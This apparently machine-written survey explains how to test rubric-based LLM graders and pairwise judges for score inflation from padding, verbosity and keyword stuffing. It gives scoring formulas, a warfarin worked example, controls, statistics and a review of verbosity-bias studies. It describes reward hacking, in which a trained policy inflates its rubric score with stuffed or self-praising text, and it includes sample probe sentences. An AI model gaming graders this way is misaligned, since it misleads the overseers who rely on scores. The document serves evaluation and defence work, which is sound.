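# Padding, verbosity and keyword stuffing as tests of rubric graders

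## What a rubric grader does and what these tests ask of it

A rubric grader is a language model that judges an answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and turns its verdicts into a score. Each criterion has a weight, and the grader usually marks it as met or not met. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call this kind of list an analytic rubric, whereas a holistic rubric gives one overall mark for several criteria together. Separate verdicts show which requirements an answer missed and let researchers measure how reliable the grader is on each criterion.

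Padding, verbosity and keyword-stuffing tests check whether extra words alone can change the score. A tester adds irrelevant text, repetition or terms from the criteria to an answer and has the grader score both versions. The added text gives the reader nothing useful, so if the score goes up, the grader has made a mistake.

Developers use rubric graders mostly where no program can check an answer, such as a reply to a worried patient. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is typical. It has 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which physicians wrote for the individual conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version of the benchmark, the grader receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, so scoring a single reply can take 10 to 20 calls to the grader. A sample rubric there, for a woman who is afraid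 of starting insulin, gives 7 points for instructions on safety monitoring and 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and subtracts 8 for invented clinical information. Other benchmarks weight all criteria equally. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, attaches 30 yes-or-no criteria to each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases.

Rubric graders also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model (the policy) more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In mathematics and coding, the reward can come from the final result or a test suite. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing practice of using the rubric score as the reward in medicine, science and instruction following. Rubrics appeal partly because they break the feedback into parts that people can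 read and adjust, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a single number whose origin is hard to trace (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

A pairwise judge is a language model that compares two answers to the same question and decides which is better, often without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used pairwise judges to check their rubric graders. The judges rated both answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then gave each an overall mark. The researchers ran every pair in both orders so that position would not decide the result. A judge that forms an overall impression can take length as a sign of thoroughness, or as bloat. A rubric grader has less room to do this, at least in theory. It only decides whether an answer meets each criterion,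 so irrelevant text should not affect the score.

### From verdicts to a score

Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader marks the criterion met and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the points for the positive criteria that the answer meets, plus the points for the negative criteria that it avoids, all divided by the sum of the absolute weights. It lies between 0 and 1.

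HealthBench instead gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An answer that meets a negative criterion loses those points, and the total is divided by the sum of the positive points only. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode that raises each answer's score to zero if it is negative, while Inspect Evals lets individual scores go below zero and clips only the average. If added keywords lift a bad answer from −0.4 to −0.1, clipping each answer hides the change because both scores become zero.

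Criteria also differ in how an answer earns the points. A presence-based criterion requires the answer to contain something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while an absence-based criterion requires it to avoid something, such as an error or an invented detail. The sign of the weight doesn't determine which type a criterion is. "Contains no medical error" at +4 and "contains a medical error" at −4 are both absence-based, and the formula above scores them identically. Ravichandran and colleagues show a rubric for a bleeding emergency that deducts 10 points if the reply fails to direct the user to emergency help. That criterion is presence-based despite its negative weight, because a reply can avoid the deduction only by including the instruction.

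Most of the weight in existing rubrics is on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, rather than whether it avoids something. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and these presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for absence-based ones. On HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Their explanation is that a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. Added text might therefore wrongly satisfy many criteria, while few would count against it.

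### A worked example

The drug warfarin slows clotting. The liver needs vitamin K to activate clotting factors, and warfarin blocks a step in the recycling of used vitamin K. The trial protocol *Effect of medication timing on anticoagulation stability in users of warfarin* explains that vitamin K fresh from food largely escapes the block, so a diet rich in it can counteract the drug. Vanderbilt Health's *For Warfarin* says that more vitamin K than usual makes clots easier to form and less can lead to dangerous bleeding, and it advises patients to talk to their provider before a big change of diet.

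Now take an invented question with an invented rubric. Why should a patient on warfarin keep vitamin K intake steady? The criteria are:

- states that vitamin K counteracts warfarin (5 points);
- explains that a sudden rise in vitamin K weakens the drug and raises the risk of clots (3 points);
- advises telling the clinician before a large change of diet (2 points);
- contains a medical error (−4 points).

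The absolute weights add up to 14. Suppose the answer is "Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so the amount you eat should stay about the same from day to day." It earns 5 points for stating the counteraction and 4 for containing no error, so it scores 9/14, or 0.64. An empty answer also contains no error, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29. Under HealthBench's rule, the two answers would score 5/10 and 0.

A tester can then make four edited copies, or probes, by adding one sentence to the answer.

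| Copy | Added sentence | Why the verdicts should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | "Vitamins are nutrients that the body needs in small amounts, and many people take an interest in healthy eating." | True, but no help with the question |
| Repeated | "In other words, vitamin K works against warfarin, so your daily intake should not vary much." | The claim already has its 5 points |
| Stuffed | "Key topics here are sudden rises, drug strength, clots, the clinician and changes of diet." | Mentions clots and the clinician without a claim about either |
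| Restated | "This answer fully explains the effect of a sudden rise and gives the right advice about the clinician." | Announces an explanation and advice that are missing |

The correct score for all four is 0.64. A grader that wrongly credits the stuffed copy with only the clot explanation gives it 12/14, or 0.86. If the grader also credits the advice about the clinician, the score rises to 14/14, even though the answer tells the patient neither thing. On HealthBench's scale, the same two false credits would raise the score from 0.5 to 1.0, so the size of the jump depends partly on the scoring rule.

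The clot criterion has two parts, the weaker drug and the higher risk of clots. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the grader to mark a criterion met only if every part of it holds, with an exception for examples after words like "such as". A response that correctly said a sudden rise weakens warfarin would therefore earn nothing if it left out the clots. A list of topics doesn't state either part, so it wouldn't meet the criterion either.

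Probes must be worded carefully. If the restated copy had said "this answer explains that a sudden rise weakens the drug and raises clot risk", a patient would have learned the fact from that sentence, and a grader could reasonably have given the 3 points. The padding must also be medically sound, because an error in it would lower the correct score to 5/14, or 0.36.

Placement can also matter. The emergency rubric in Ravichandran and colleagues has a 10-point criterion for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences. If three sentences of padding are added before a good reply, it no longer meets that criterion, so a lower score would be correct even though every useful word is still there.

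### Inflation and missing penalty

A grader can fail these tests in two ways: inflation, where the score rises although the answer has gained nothing, and a missing penalty, where the score stays the same although the answer has become worse to read.

Inflation is always an error by the grader, leaving aside random variation between repeated gradings. If no criterion has changed its true status, correct verdicts cannot raise the score, whatever the rubric contains. Results on ordinary, unedited answers give some reason to look for errors in this direction. Mahmoud and colleagues compared cheaper graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%; in science the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. This grader therefore leaned towards giving credit, though the figures do not measure how padding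 affects it.

Whether a grader should penalize padding depends on the rubric. The warfarin rubric has no criterion on length or repetition, so a grader that leaves the padded copy at 0.64 has applied it correctly. A reader may well prefer the shorter answer, but if that preference should count, the solution is to change the rubric rather than use a better grader.

Suppose the author adds a criterion, "is overly verbose", at −2. The absolute weights now sum to 16, and the original answer scores 11/16, or 0.69. A copy with enough padding to count as verbose should score 9/16, or 0.56. If the grader still gives that copy 0.69, the grader has made a mistake, because the rubric now penalizes verbosity. Such criteria exist; the grading instructions in Mahmoud and colleagues give "Is overly verbose" as one example of an undesirable property.

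A grader may miss verbosity even when the rubric includes a criterion for length. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the model Gemini-3-Flash as a grader on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with response length as one of six criteria. It caught 70% of the answers labeled too brief in the reference data but only 14% of those labeled too verbose, so a grader like this would leave most verbose answers unpenalized. The test covered one model and a small artificial set, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but the gap is large.

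*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that, in a language-model system for scoring written test responses, meaningless padding did not raise scores and duplicated text generally lowered them. Whether the lower scores were correct depends on the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion that repetition violates, a grader that lowers the score for repetition is departing from it, even if most readers would agree with the lower score.

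Some evaluators handle length outside the rubric. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, subtracts a small amount for each character above 2,000, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). With such a correction, padding can lower the final score even when the grader is right to ignore it. A tester therefore has to say whether the test is of the rubric score or the corrected one.

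Before running the grader, a tester should therefore specify that the score must not rise and decide whether it should fall. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a project on grading long research reports, lengthened 30 reports by 40% with irrelevant text, or duplicated paragraphs, and found no detectable net change in scores under either of two judges. Within the precision that 30 reports allow, this suggests that padding did not inflate the scores, but it leaves open whether a report padded by 40% deserves the same score as the original.

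Testers have good reason to run these probes before training starts. Training reinforces whatever the grader overrates, so a mistake that affects a few benchmark answers can spread through the policy's output. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen with a weak grader. A few hundred grader calls can expose such a weakness beforehand, whereas each of their main training runs used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half.

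## How to build the tests and measure the result

### Choosing the base answers

A test for score inflation needs answers that can still gain points. Extra text cannot raise the score of an answer that already meets every positive criterion, so a set full of such answers will make any grader look robust. The tester should collect answers that leave several criteria unmet, and people rather than the grader should decide which criteria are unmet. If there are too few such answers, the tester can take a complete answer and delete the sentence that meets a criterion.

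The answers should also vary in quality, because a grader may treat a padded weak answer differently from a padded strong one. Walsh and Ivan, in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, divided their system's five-point scale into ten bins and drew up to two student responses from each bin for each of 30 questions, for a total of 545. When answers are selected by score, some of the low scores are due to chance and will rise on regrading even if the answers are unedited, so the baseline should come from a fresh grading made after the selection.

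If two careful people can't agree whether an answer meets a criterion, nobody can say that the grader credited it falsely, so such criteria have to be removed before the test starts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a benchmark of 2,458 human-labeled verdicts on research reports and the work logs of coding agents. They removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached.

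### Six edits, in graded doses

| Edit | What the tester adds | Unit of dose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Sentences copied from the answer | Share of original length | Breaks a criterion on length or structure |
| Reworded repetition | The same claims in new words | Share of original length | The new wording supplies a missing qualifier |
| Off-topic text | Sound sentences on another subject | Share of original length | Breaks a criterion on relevance |
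| On-topic filler | General remarks on the subject | Share of original length | Contains a fact that a criterion asks for |
| Criterion terms | Words from unmet criteria, with no claim | Number of terms | A term is itself the required answer |
| Criterion restatement | A statement that the answer meets a criterion | Number of criteria restated | The statement includes the required fact |

For the first four edits, reasonable doses would be 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the original length. For criterion terms, the tester might start with one term from one unmet criterion and work up to all the main terms from all of them. It helps if each larger dose contains the smaller ones, because differences in scores between doses then come from the amount of text and not from a change of subject. Walsh and Ivan used a different text for each length. A sentence naming the skill under test made responses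 14% longer on average, and a retelling of the scenario made them 77% longer. Neither changed the scores, but if one had, its length and its content would have explained the change equally well.

Keyword-stuffing tests should cover single terms and whole phrases separately. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tested models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The tests inserted either the full query or its separate words into passages of random words and into real but non-relevant passages. The correct label was always 0, so the error was the labels' average distance from 0. A rubric test can copy this by adding isolated terms from a criterion to one version of an answer and the criterion's complete wording to another.

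A test response can safely restate a criterion in full only if the criterion's wording doesn't contain the required answer. If it does, as in the warfarin example, the restatement earns the points fairly. A criterion such as "explains how the two treatments differ" can be restated in full because its wording doesn't contain the explanation. The tester should sort the criteria by this property before writing the restatements.

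Edits should normally be whole sentences added at the end of an answer, because scattering words through it can damage it. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) found that adding supposedly non-influential words to students' science answers made a grader less accurate. They suggest that the added words may have changed the sentences' meaning or made them ungrammatical. A lower score after such an edit could therefore be correct, because the edit may have made the answer worse.

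### Checking that the edits are empty

On-topic filler written by a language model is the hardest edit to keep free of content that meets rubric criteria. Rubric authors list the facts that matter to a question, and a model asked to write about the same question will tend to produce those facts. The risk grows with the amount of filler. If each filler sentence had a 2% chance of meeting an unmet criterion, twenty independent sentences would have a 33% chance of meeting at least one.

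A model told to add nothing of value may still add content that deserves points. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) includes a prompt for inflating an answer's rubric score while preserving its flaws. The prompt forbids genuine improvements but asks for one or two "correct but trivial facts". A fact that is trivial for one question may be worth five points on another rubric. Filler written by hand can have the same problem. One of Walsh and Ivan's additions was a stock sentence promising a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental approach. Scores rose slightly, but the test measured interpersonal skills, and they accept that the sentence added meaningful content, so the rise is weak evidence of a scoring error.

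A safer method is to write a bank of general sentences before looking at the rubrics, then check each sentence against the rubric of every answer it will be added to. Two people should then read the edited answers alongside the unmet criteria, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and mark whether any criterion is now met. If each larger dose contains all the text of the smaller ones, they only need to read the largest for criteria that require content, because a shorter part of the added text can't supply a fact that the whole text lacks.

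Peng and colleagues' annotation rules suit this job well. Their annotators marked a criterion unmet if the output discussed a related topic but left out a required qualifier, number, step or conclusion. Mentioning one of several required conditions was not enough, and a coding agent's stated plan did not count as evidence that it had acted. Paraphrases counted unless the criterion demanded exact words. Two groups independently labeled the whole benchmark, agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts, and resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence. A test therefore needs a procedure for settling disagreements, even when trained annotators follow written rules.

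Checking only a sample takes less work but leaves more doubt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of rubrics used as rewards, reports human agreement on 38 of 40 cases, including all 13 honest answers that served as baselines. Two disagreements in 40 are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 17%, which would be too imprecise for a test meant to detect a false-credit rate of a few percent.

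When an edit meets a criterion, the tester should remove that criterion from the count for every version of the answer. The tester must decide this from the human labels alone, because a tester who looks at the grader's verdicts first may be tempted to explain away the errors the test is meant to find.

### Controls

The simplest control is to grade the unedited answer again. Language models can give different verdicts on the same input, and without this step a tester will count ordinary variation as an effect of the edit. The variation is often small. Peng and colleagues repeated their coding evaluation with six graders and estimated standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.08 points in overall accuracy, on a 100-point scale. Individual borderline verdicts can still flip even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

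Repeating each grading several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent mistake. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, graded each coding criterion nine times and was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. On those, a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more certain. If keyword stuffing consistently fools a grader, the test can still detect this when voting is used, but voting won't protect the grader in use.

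Stuffing an answer with criterion terms also makes it longer, so a second control separates the effect of length from the effect of the terms. The tester adds equally long text without those terms to another copy of the original answer, ideally a list of terms from another question's rubric in the same format and place. The difference in score between this copy and the regraded original estimates the effect of adding that kind of text, and the difference between this copy and the stuffed one estimates the effect of the criterion's own words.

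The tester also needs a copy with real new content, which should gain points. Without it, an unchanged score after padding could just mean that the grader misses real changes too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the answers in 1,000 HealthBench conversations fixed and used a small model to rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The judge should have reversed its verdicts, but did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. A judge that unresponsive could easily pass a padding test. To make the control copy, the tester adds one sentence that meets one unmet criterion, then checks that the grader credits that criterion and no other.

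Walsh and Ivan used a similar control, pairing responses with the wrong questions. The mean score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, so the same system's stable scores under padding were not due to a general failure to respond to changes.

A grader that sees a reference answer could credit a stuffed answer for content that only the reference contains, so this is worth checking too. Deng and colleagues replaced student answers with fixed attack strings such as "solution". The grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, rejected over 90% of them, but for some of the answers it wrongly accepted, it filled in the missing justification from the reference answer.

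Everything else should stay the same between versions, including the grader's instructions. Many prompts warn against keyword matching. Two of the templates in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) tell the grader to judge by meaning or semantic evidence, not by keywords. A result from a prompt without this warning may not hold for a grader that has it, so the tester should test with the prompt that will be used in practice.

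### The measures

Let $R_i^0$ be the score of answer $i$ in a fresh grading of the unedited text, and $R_i^e$ its score after edit $e$. Over $N$ prompts with one answer each, the mean paired score change is

$$\bar{\Delta}_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^e - R_i^0\right)$$

Comparing versions of the same answer removes the effect of the large differences in quality between answers. If the tester grades a version several times, $R$ is the average grade.

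The false-credit rate looks at individual verdicts. Let $U$ be the set of all answer-criterion pairs with positive weight that people judged unmet, both before and after the edit, and let $g_{ik}^v$ be 1 if the grader marks criterion $k$ met in version $v$ of answer $i$. Then

$$F_v = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,k)\in U} g_{ik}^v$$

and the net effect of an edit is $F_e - F_0$. Edits can also make a grader overlook content that is there. With $M$ as the set of positive criteria that people judged met in both versions, the share lost is

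$$L_v = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,k)\in M}\left(1-g_{ik}^v\right)$$

As before, the tester subtracts the figure for the regraded original. Negative criteria need a separate count because, on these criteria, inflation means that a deserved penalty disappears, for example when a grader misses a factual error once the answer is twice as long.

Suppose a tester has 200 prompts with 600 unmet criteria between them, three per answer. The numbers are invented.

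| Version | Unmet criteria credited | False-credit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, graded again | 18 of 600 | 3% |
| Equally long text without criterion terms | 30 of 600 | 5% |
| Stuffed with criterion terms | 90 of 600 | 15% |

Stuffing has a net effect of 12 percentage points. Neutral text produces two of those points, so the criterion terms account for the other ten. Reporting the raw 15% would overstate the effect because it includes errors that the grader makes even without stuffing.

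The effect on the mean score looks much smaller. The 72 extra credits come to 0.36 per answer, so if every rubric has ten equally weighted positive criteria, the mean score rises by just 0.036. Errors in the other direction could shrink the rise further. Each answer meets seven criteria, or 1,400 in all, and if the stuffing also made the grader miss 70 more of those than usual, the mean score would rise by only 0.001 despite 142 additional errors. Rao and Callison-Burch saw changes partly cancel in this way when they gave a grader five worked examples. Of 819 verdicts on chemistry answers, 54 became correct and 32 became wrong.

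*RubricsTree* (2026), a framework for evaluating personal health assistants, degrades the input and reports the share of items whose score falls, along with the mean relative decrease. These measures adapt easily to score inflation, where the tester reports the share of answers whose score rises and the average rise. Reporting both distinguishes a small gain on every answer from a large gain on a few, which matters if a model in training can learn to produce those few answers. Because some scores rise by chance, the share also needs a baseline from regrading the unaltered answers.

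For the doses, let $d$ run over the amounts added, with 0 for the unedited answer, and let $\bar{d}$ and $\bar{R}_i$ be the mean dose and the mean score of answer $i$ across doses. If every answer receives every dose, the average slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i\sum_d (d-\bar{d})\left(R_i(d)-\bar{R}_i\right)}{\sum_i\sum_d (d-\bar{d})^2}$$

Mean scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.56 at doses of 0, 25%, 50% and 100% of the original length give a slope of about 0.06, so doubling an answer's length adds roughly 0.06 to its score. The tester should report the mean at each dose next to the slope, because the scores may not rise in a straight line. For example, a grader might give credit for the first criterion term and ignore the next ten, so the score would jump and then stay flat.

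### Uncertainty, and how to show that nothing changed

The 600 verdicts in the example are not independent, because each answer receives three of them, and a stuffed sentence that causes a wrong verdict on one criterion may well do so on the others. Rao and Callison-Burch chose not to calculate a simple bootstrap interval for their chemistry result for this reason.

The remedy is to resample whole prompts. The tester draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and includes every criterion and version belonging to each. If several models answered the same prompt, the tester includes all their answers each time that prompt is drawn. The tester then computes the net effect and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

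Correlation between verdicts on the same answer can widen the interval considerably. Treating the 600 verdicts as independent, and the errors in the two versions as unrelated, gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 15 points around the net effect of 12. If verdicts within an answer correlate at 0.5, the variance doubles and the interval grows to about 7.5 to 16.5. The grader still clearly fails, but a net effect of 4 points would change from significant to inconclusive.

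An inconclusive result is easy to misread as evidence that a grader resists padding. Suppose padding raises the mean score by 0.01 in a test with 20 prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The change is not significant, but the data are compatible with inflation of 0.07, which could reorder a leaderboard. If a test with 1,000 prompts finds the same change with an interval from 0.002 to 0.018, the change is significant, yet the result is good evidence that any inflation is small. A significance test only checks whether the effect differs from zero, and a small enough study will nearly always fail to detect a difference.

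An equivalence test checks whether the effect lies within a margin that the tester has declared too small to matter. The usual version is two one-sided tests, one against a rise larger than the margin and one against a fall larger than the margin. At the 5% level, the grader passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. When only inflation matters, the tester can just check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

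Whether an edit passes an equivalence test can depend on the margin, as the results in Walsh and Ivan show. They chose their sample size to get 95% intervals narrower than 0.2 standard deviations. Naming the skill under test changed scores by −0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.07, and retelling the scenario changed them by 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.09. Both edits would pass with an upward margin of 0.1, but neither would pass with 0.05. Walsh and Ivan did not run an equivalence test, and choosing a margin after seeing the intervals would make the test pointless.

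The margin should depend on the decision that the scores will support. If two models on a leaderboard are typically 0.02 apart, a margin of 0.05 is too large. Training requires even more caution, because an average over ordinary padding is weak evidence about the one kind of padding that a policy might discover and repeat.

### One call or many

A grader can judge each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one. Separate calls cost more, but Rao and Callison-Burch make them the default in their software because when a grader judges several qualities together, a good impression of one can affect its judgment of another. If that happens with stuffed answers, scores from a single call should be easier to inflate, because wrongly crediting one criterion could lead the grader to credit others. But a grader that sees the whole rubric might detect that an answer merely echoes it.

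The choice of method changes verdicts on ordinary answers. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on HealthBench. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as grader, 88.7% of individual verdicts were the same under both methods, but the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Random variation can't explain much of this, since each grader's verdicts matched across repeated runs at least 98% of the time.

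Switching from separate calls to a single call can raise some marks and lower others. In one example from the study, a smaller Qwen model graded an answer on comprehension, factuality and readability, and the switch raised the comprehension mark from 3 to 4 out of 5 and lowered the factuality mark from 3 to 2. Neither method was clearly more accurate, judged by agreement with GPT-4.1, which is itself only another model. Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often when using a single call (77.3% against 72.9%), and Qwen3-32B agreed slightly more often when using separate calls (83.0% against 81.5%).

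Peng and colleagues compared graders with human labels and found that the effect of combining criteria on accuracy depends on the material. On research reports, putting two to four criteria in a call changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, depending on the grader and the number of criteria. On coding logs, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), every grader lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. The accuracy measure weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a loss could come from crediting unmet criteria, missing met ones, or both.

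Neither study graded padded or stuffed answers, so it's unclear whether scores are easier to inflate with a single call or with separate calls. A direct comparison would grade the same probes with both methods. It would also regrade the unedited answers with both, because the methods may have different background error rates. The comparison is then the net false-credit rate with a single call minus the net rate with separate calls. Human labels should define the unmet criteria for both methods, because if each method's own first verdicts defined them, the two rates would refer to different sets of criteria.

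## Longer answers and pairwise judges

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for the longer of two answers with the same substance. Much of the research on it concerns pairwise judges. In a pairwise padding test, the judge compares an answer with a padded copy and should call a tie or choose the original.

### The first tests

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) picked 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. The answers were to questions from MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn chat questions. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the new list before the old one, so a five-item list became ten items with every point made twice. A judge failed if it rated the longer version better than the original.

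Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges called a tie between two identical answers, so the two weaker ones could detect an exact copy but usually failed on a paraphrase. Some of their failures may have come from the order of the answers. In a separate test with pairs of similar answers, Claude-v1 favored the first answer 75% of the time and GPT-3.5 favored it 50% of the time. GPT-4's failure rate is also uncertain, because 2 failures in 23 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

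Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, wanted to test more than lists. They had one small model, Vicuna-7b-v1.5, write 100 answers to each of three writing prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and they counted contradictory verdicts as a draw. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This preference was stronger for some prompts than for others, which makes it hard to correct the verdicts for length afterwards.

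Saito and colleagues point out that this does not establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. They therefore used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two conversations. GPT-4 often agreed with people when they had preferred the longer conversation, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. Their measure of verbosity bias is based on this gap and equals zero if agreement is the same in both cases. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

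Part of that gap could arise without any bias in the judge. The dataset has only one human label per pair, and some labels will be wrong. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs, people mislabel 30% of pairs at random, and the judge is perfect. The judge will agree with people on 78% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and on 61% of those where they chose the shorter one, a gap of 0.17. The measured gaps are larger, but they may not be entirely due to verbosity bias.

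### Expansion and truncation

Controlled edits avoid most of this problem because the researcher decides in advance what the longer answer contains. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses 50 expansion pairs and 25 truncation pairs. Each expansion pair contains a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178 words, that is supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The correct verdict is a tie. Each truncation pair contains a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The judge should choose the full answer.

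Soumik ran the tests on five models between April and June 2025. Soumik used the fixed 14 May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, and the open-weight judge was Meta's Llama 3.3-70B Instruct. The exact versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are unknown because Soumik used general names that the providers can point to newer versions.

The score for expansion pairs is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one. The table gives this score for a minimal prompt, a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning, and a combined prompt that also has the judge rate five qualities and see each pair in both orders. The last column gives accuracy on truncation pairs with the minimal prompt.

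| Judge | Expansion, minimal prompt | Expansion, step-by-step | Expansion, combined | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

These figures come from a corrected calculation, because the original analysis confused an answer's position with its length. The longer answer came first in 34 of the expansion pairs and second in the other 16, so Soumik recomputed the scores by checking which answer was longer. Three of the five judges then clearly leaned towards longer answers. One of the paper's summary claims is still that every model prefers concise answers, which the corrected figures contradict.

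According to Soumik, the 16 pairs are reversed because the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. If so, a judge that chose the longer answer in those pairs was choosing the original, not rewarding filler. The scores combine these pairs with the rest, so they measure a preference for length more reliably than a preference for padding.

The sample of 50 pairs may also be too small to rule out chance for the smaller scores. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance unless the judge called nearly all the other pairs ties. Even Flash's +0.24 would not be statistically significant if there were no ties. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

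High accuracy on the truncation pairs is most informative for GPT-4o and Claude. It shows that they can pick out the more complete answer, so their near-neutral scores on expansion pairs do not mean that they ignore content. It is less informative for the other three judges, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also get every truncation pair right.

The prompt strongly affected how judges treated length. GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.26 when it had to reason step by step, and Claude's slight preference for shorter answers disappeared. The five qualities in the combined prompt include completeness and depth of reasoning, which may encourage a judge to reward elaboration. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore improve a judge's agreement with people while making it more favorable to length.

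Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict, whereas Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model make answers to 100 real user questions wordier, then rewrite the wordier answers back into plain ones, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The three chatbots that served as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed most from people on length and vagueness. The wordier versions sometimes added information. The sample answer about exercise, for example, gains a recommended duration and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol. The comparison with people is therefore more useful than the 60.1% figure alone.

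### Judges released in 2026

The largest recent study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no relation between length and verdict. In March and April 2026, the researchers had 21 judges each compare pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders, then calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. It was 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0018 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0007 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

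Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models and recommend giving it less prominence when validating judges with standard pairwise prompts. They also warn that they used one prompt and one measure and switched off the built-in reasoning of several models. These are serious limits given how much the prompt changed GPT-4o's results in Soumik's tests.

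The five judges that the two studies share give another reason for doubt. Llama 3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.0011 in the larger study and a score of +0.44 on expansion pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.0025 and +0.40. Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with a noticeable lean towards shorter answers, had a slightly higher correlation than either. Some of the model versions may differ between the studies, but the correlation is nearly the same for all five judges, so it evidently doesn't detect what the expansion pairs detect.

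The likely reason is that Norman and colleagues compared ordinary answers from different models, which differ in quality as well as length. When a weak model writes long answers that deserve to lose, those losses can hide a preference for length between answers of similar quality. It would help to know the same correlation for the human votes on these pairs. If people's choices were also unrelated to length, we would expect the same of the judges, since they agree with people on roughly 80 to 85% of the pairs that people did not call a tie.

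It is therefore unclear whether the judges of 2026 would resist padding. A near-zero correlation on ordinary pairs is encouraging, but showing that the problem is gone would require testing the new models on expansion pairs, with reasoning on and off.

### Why judges prefer longer answers

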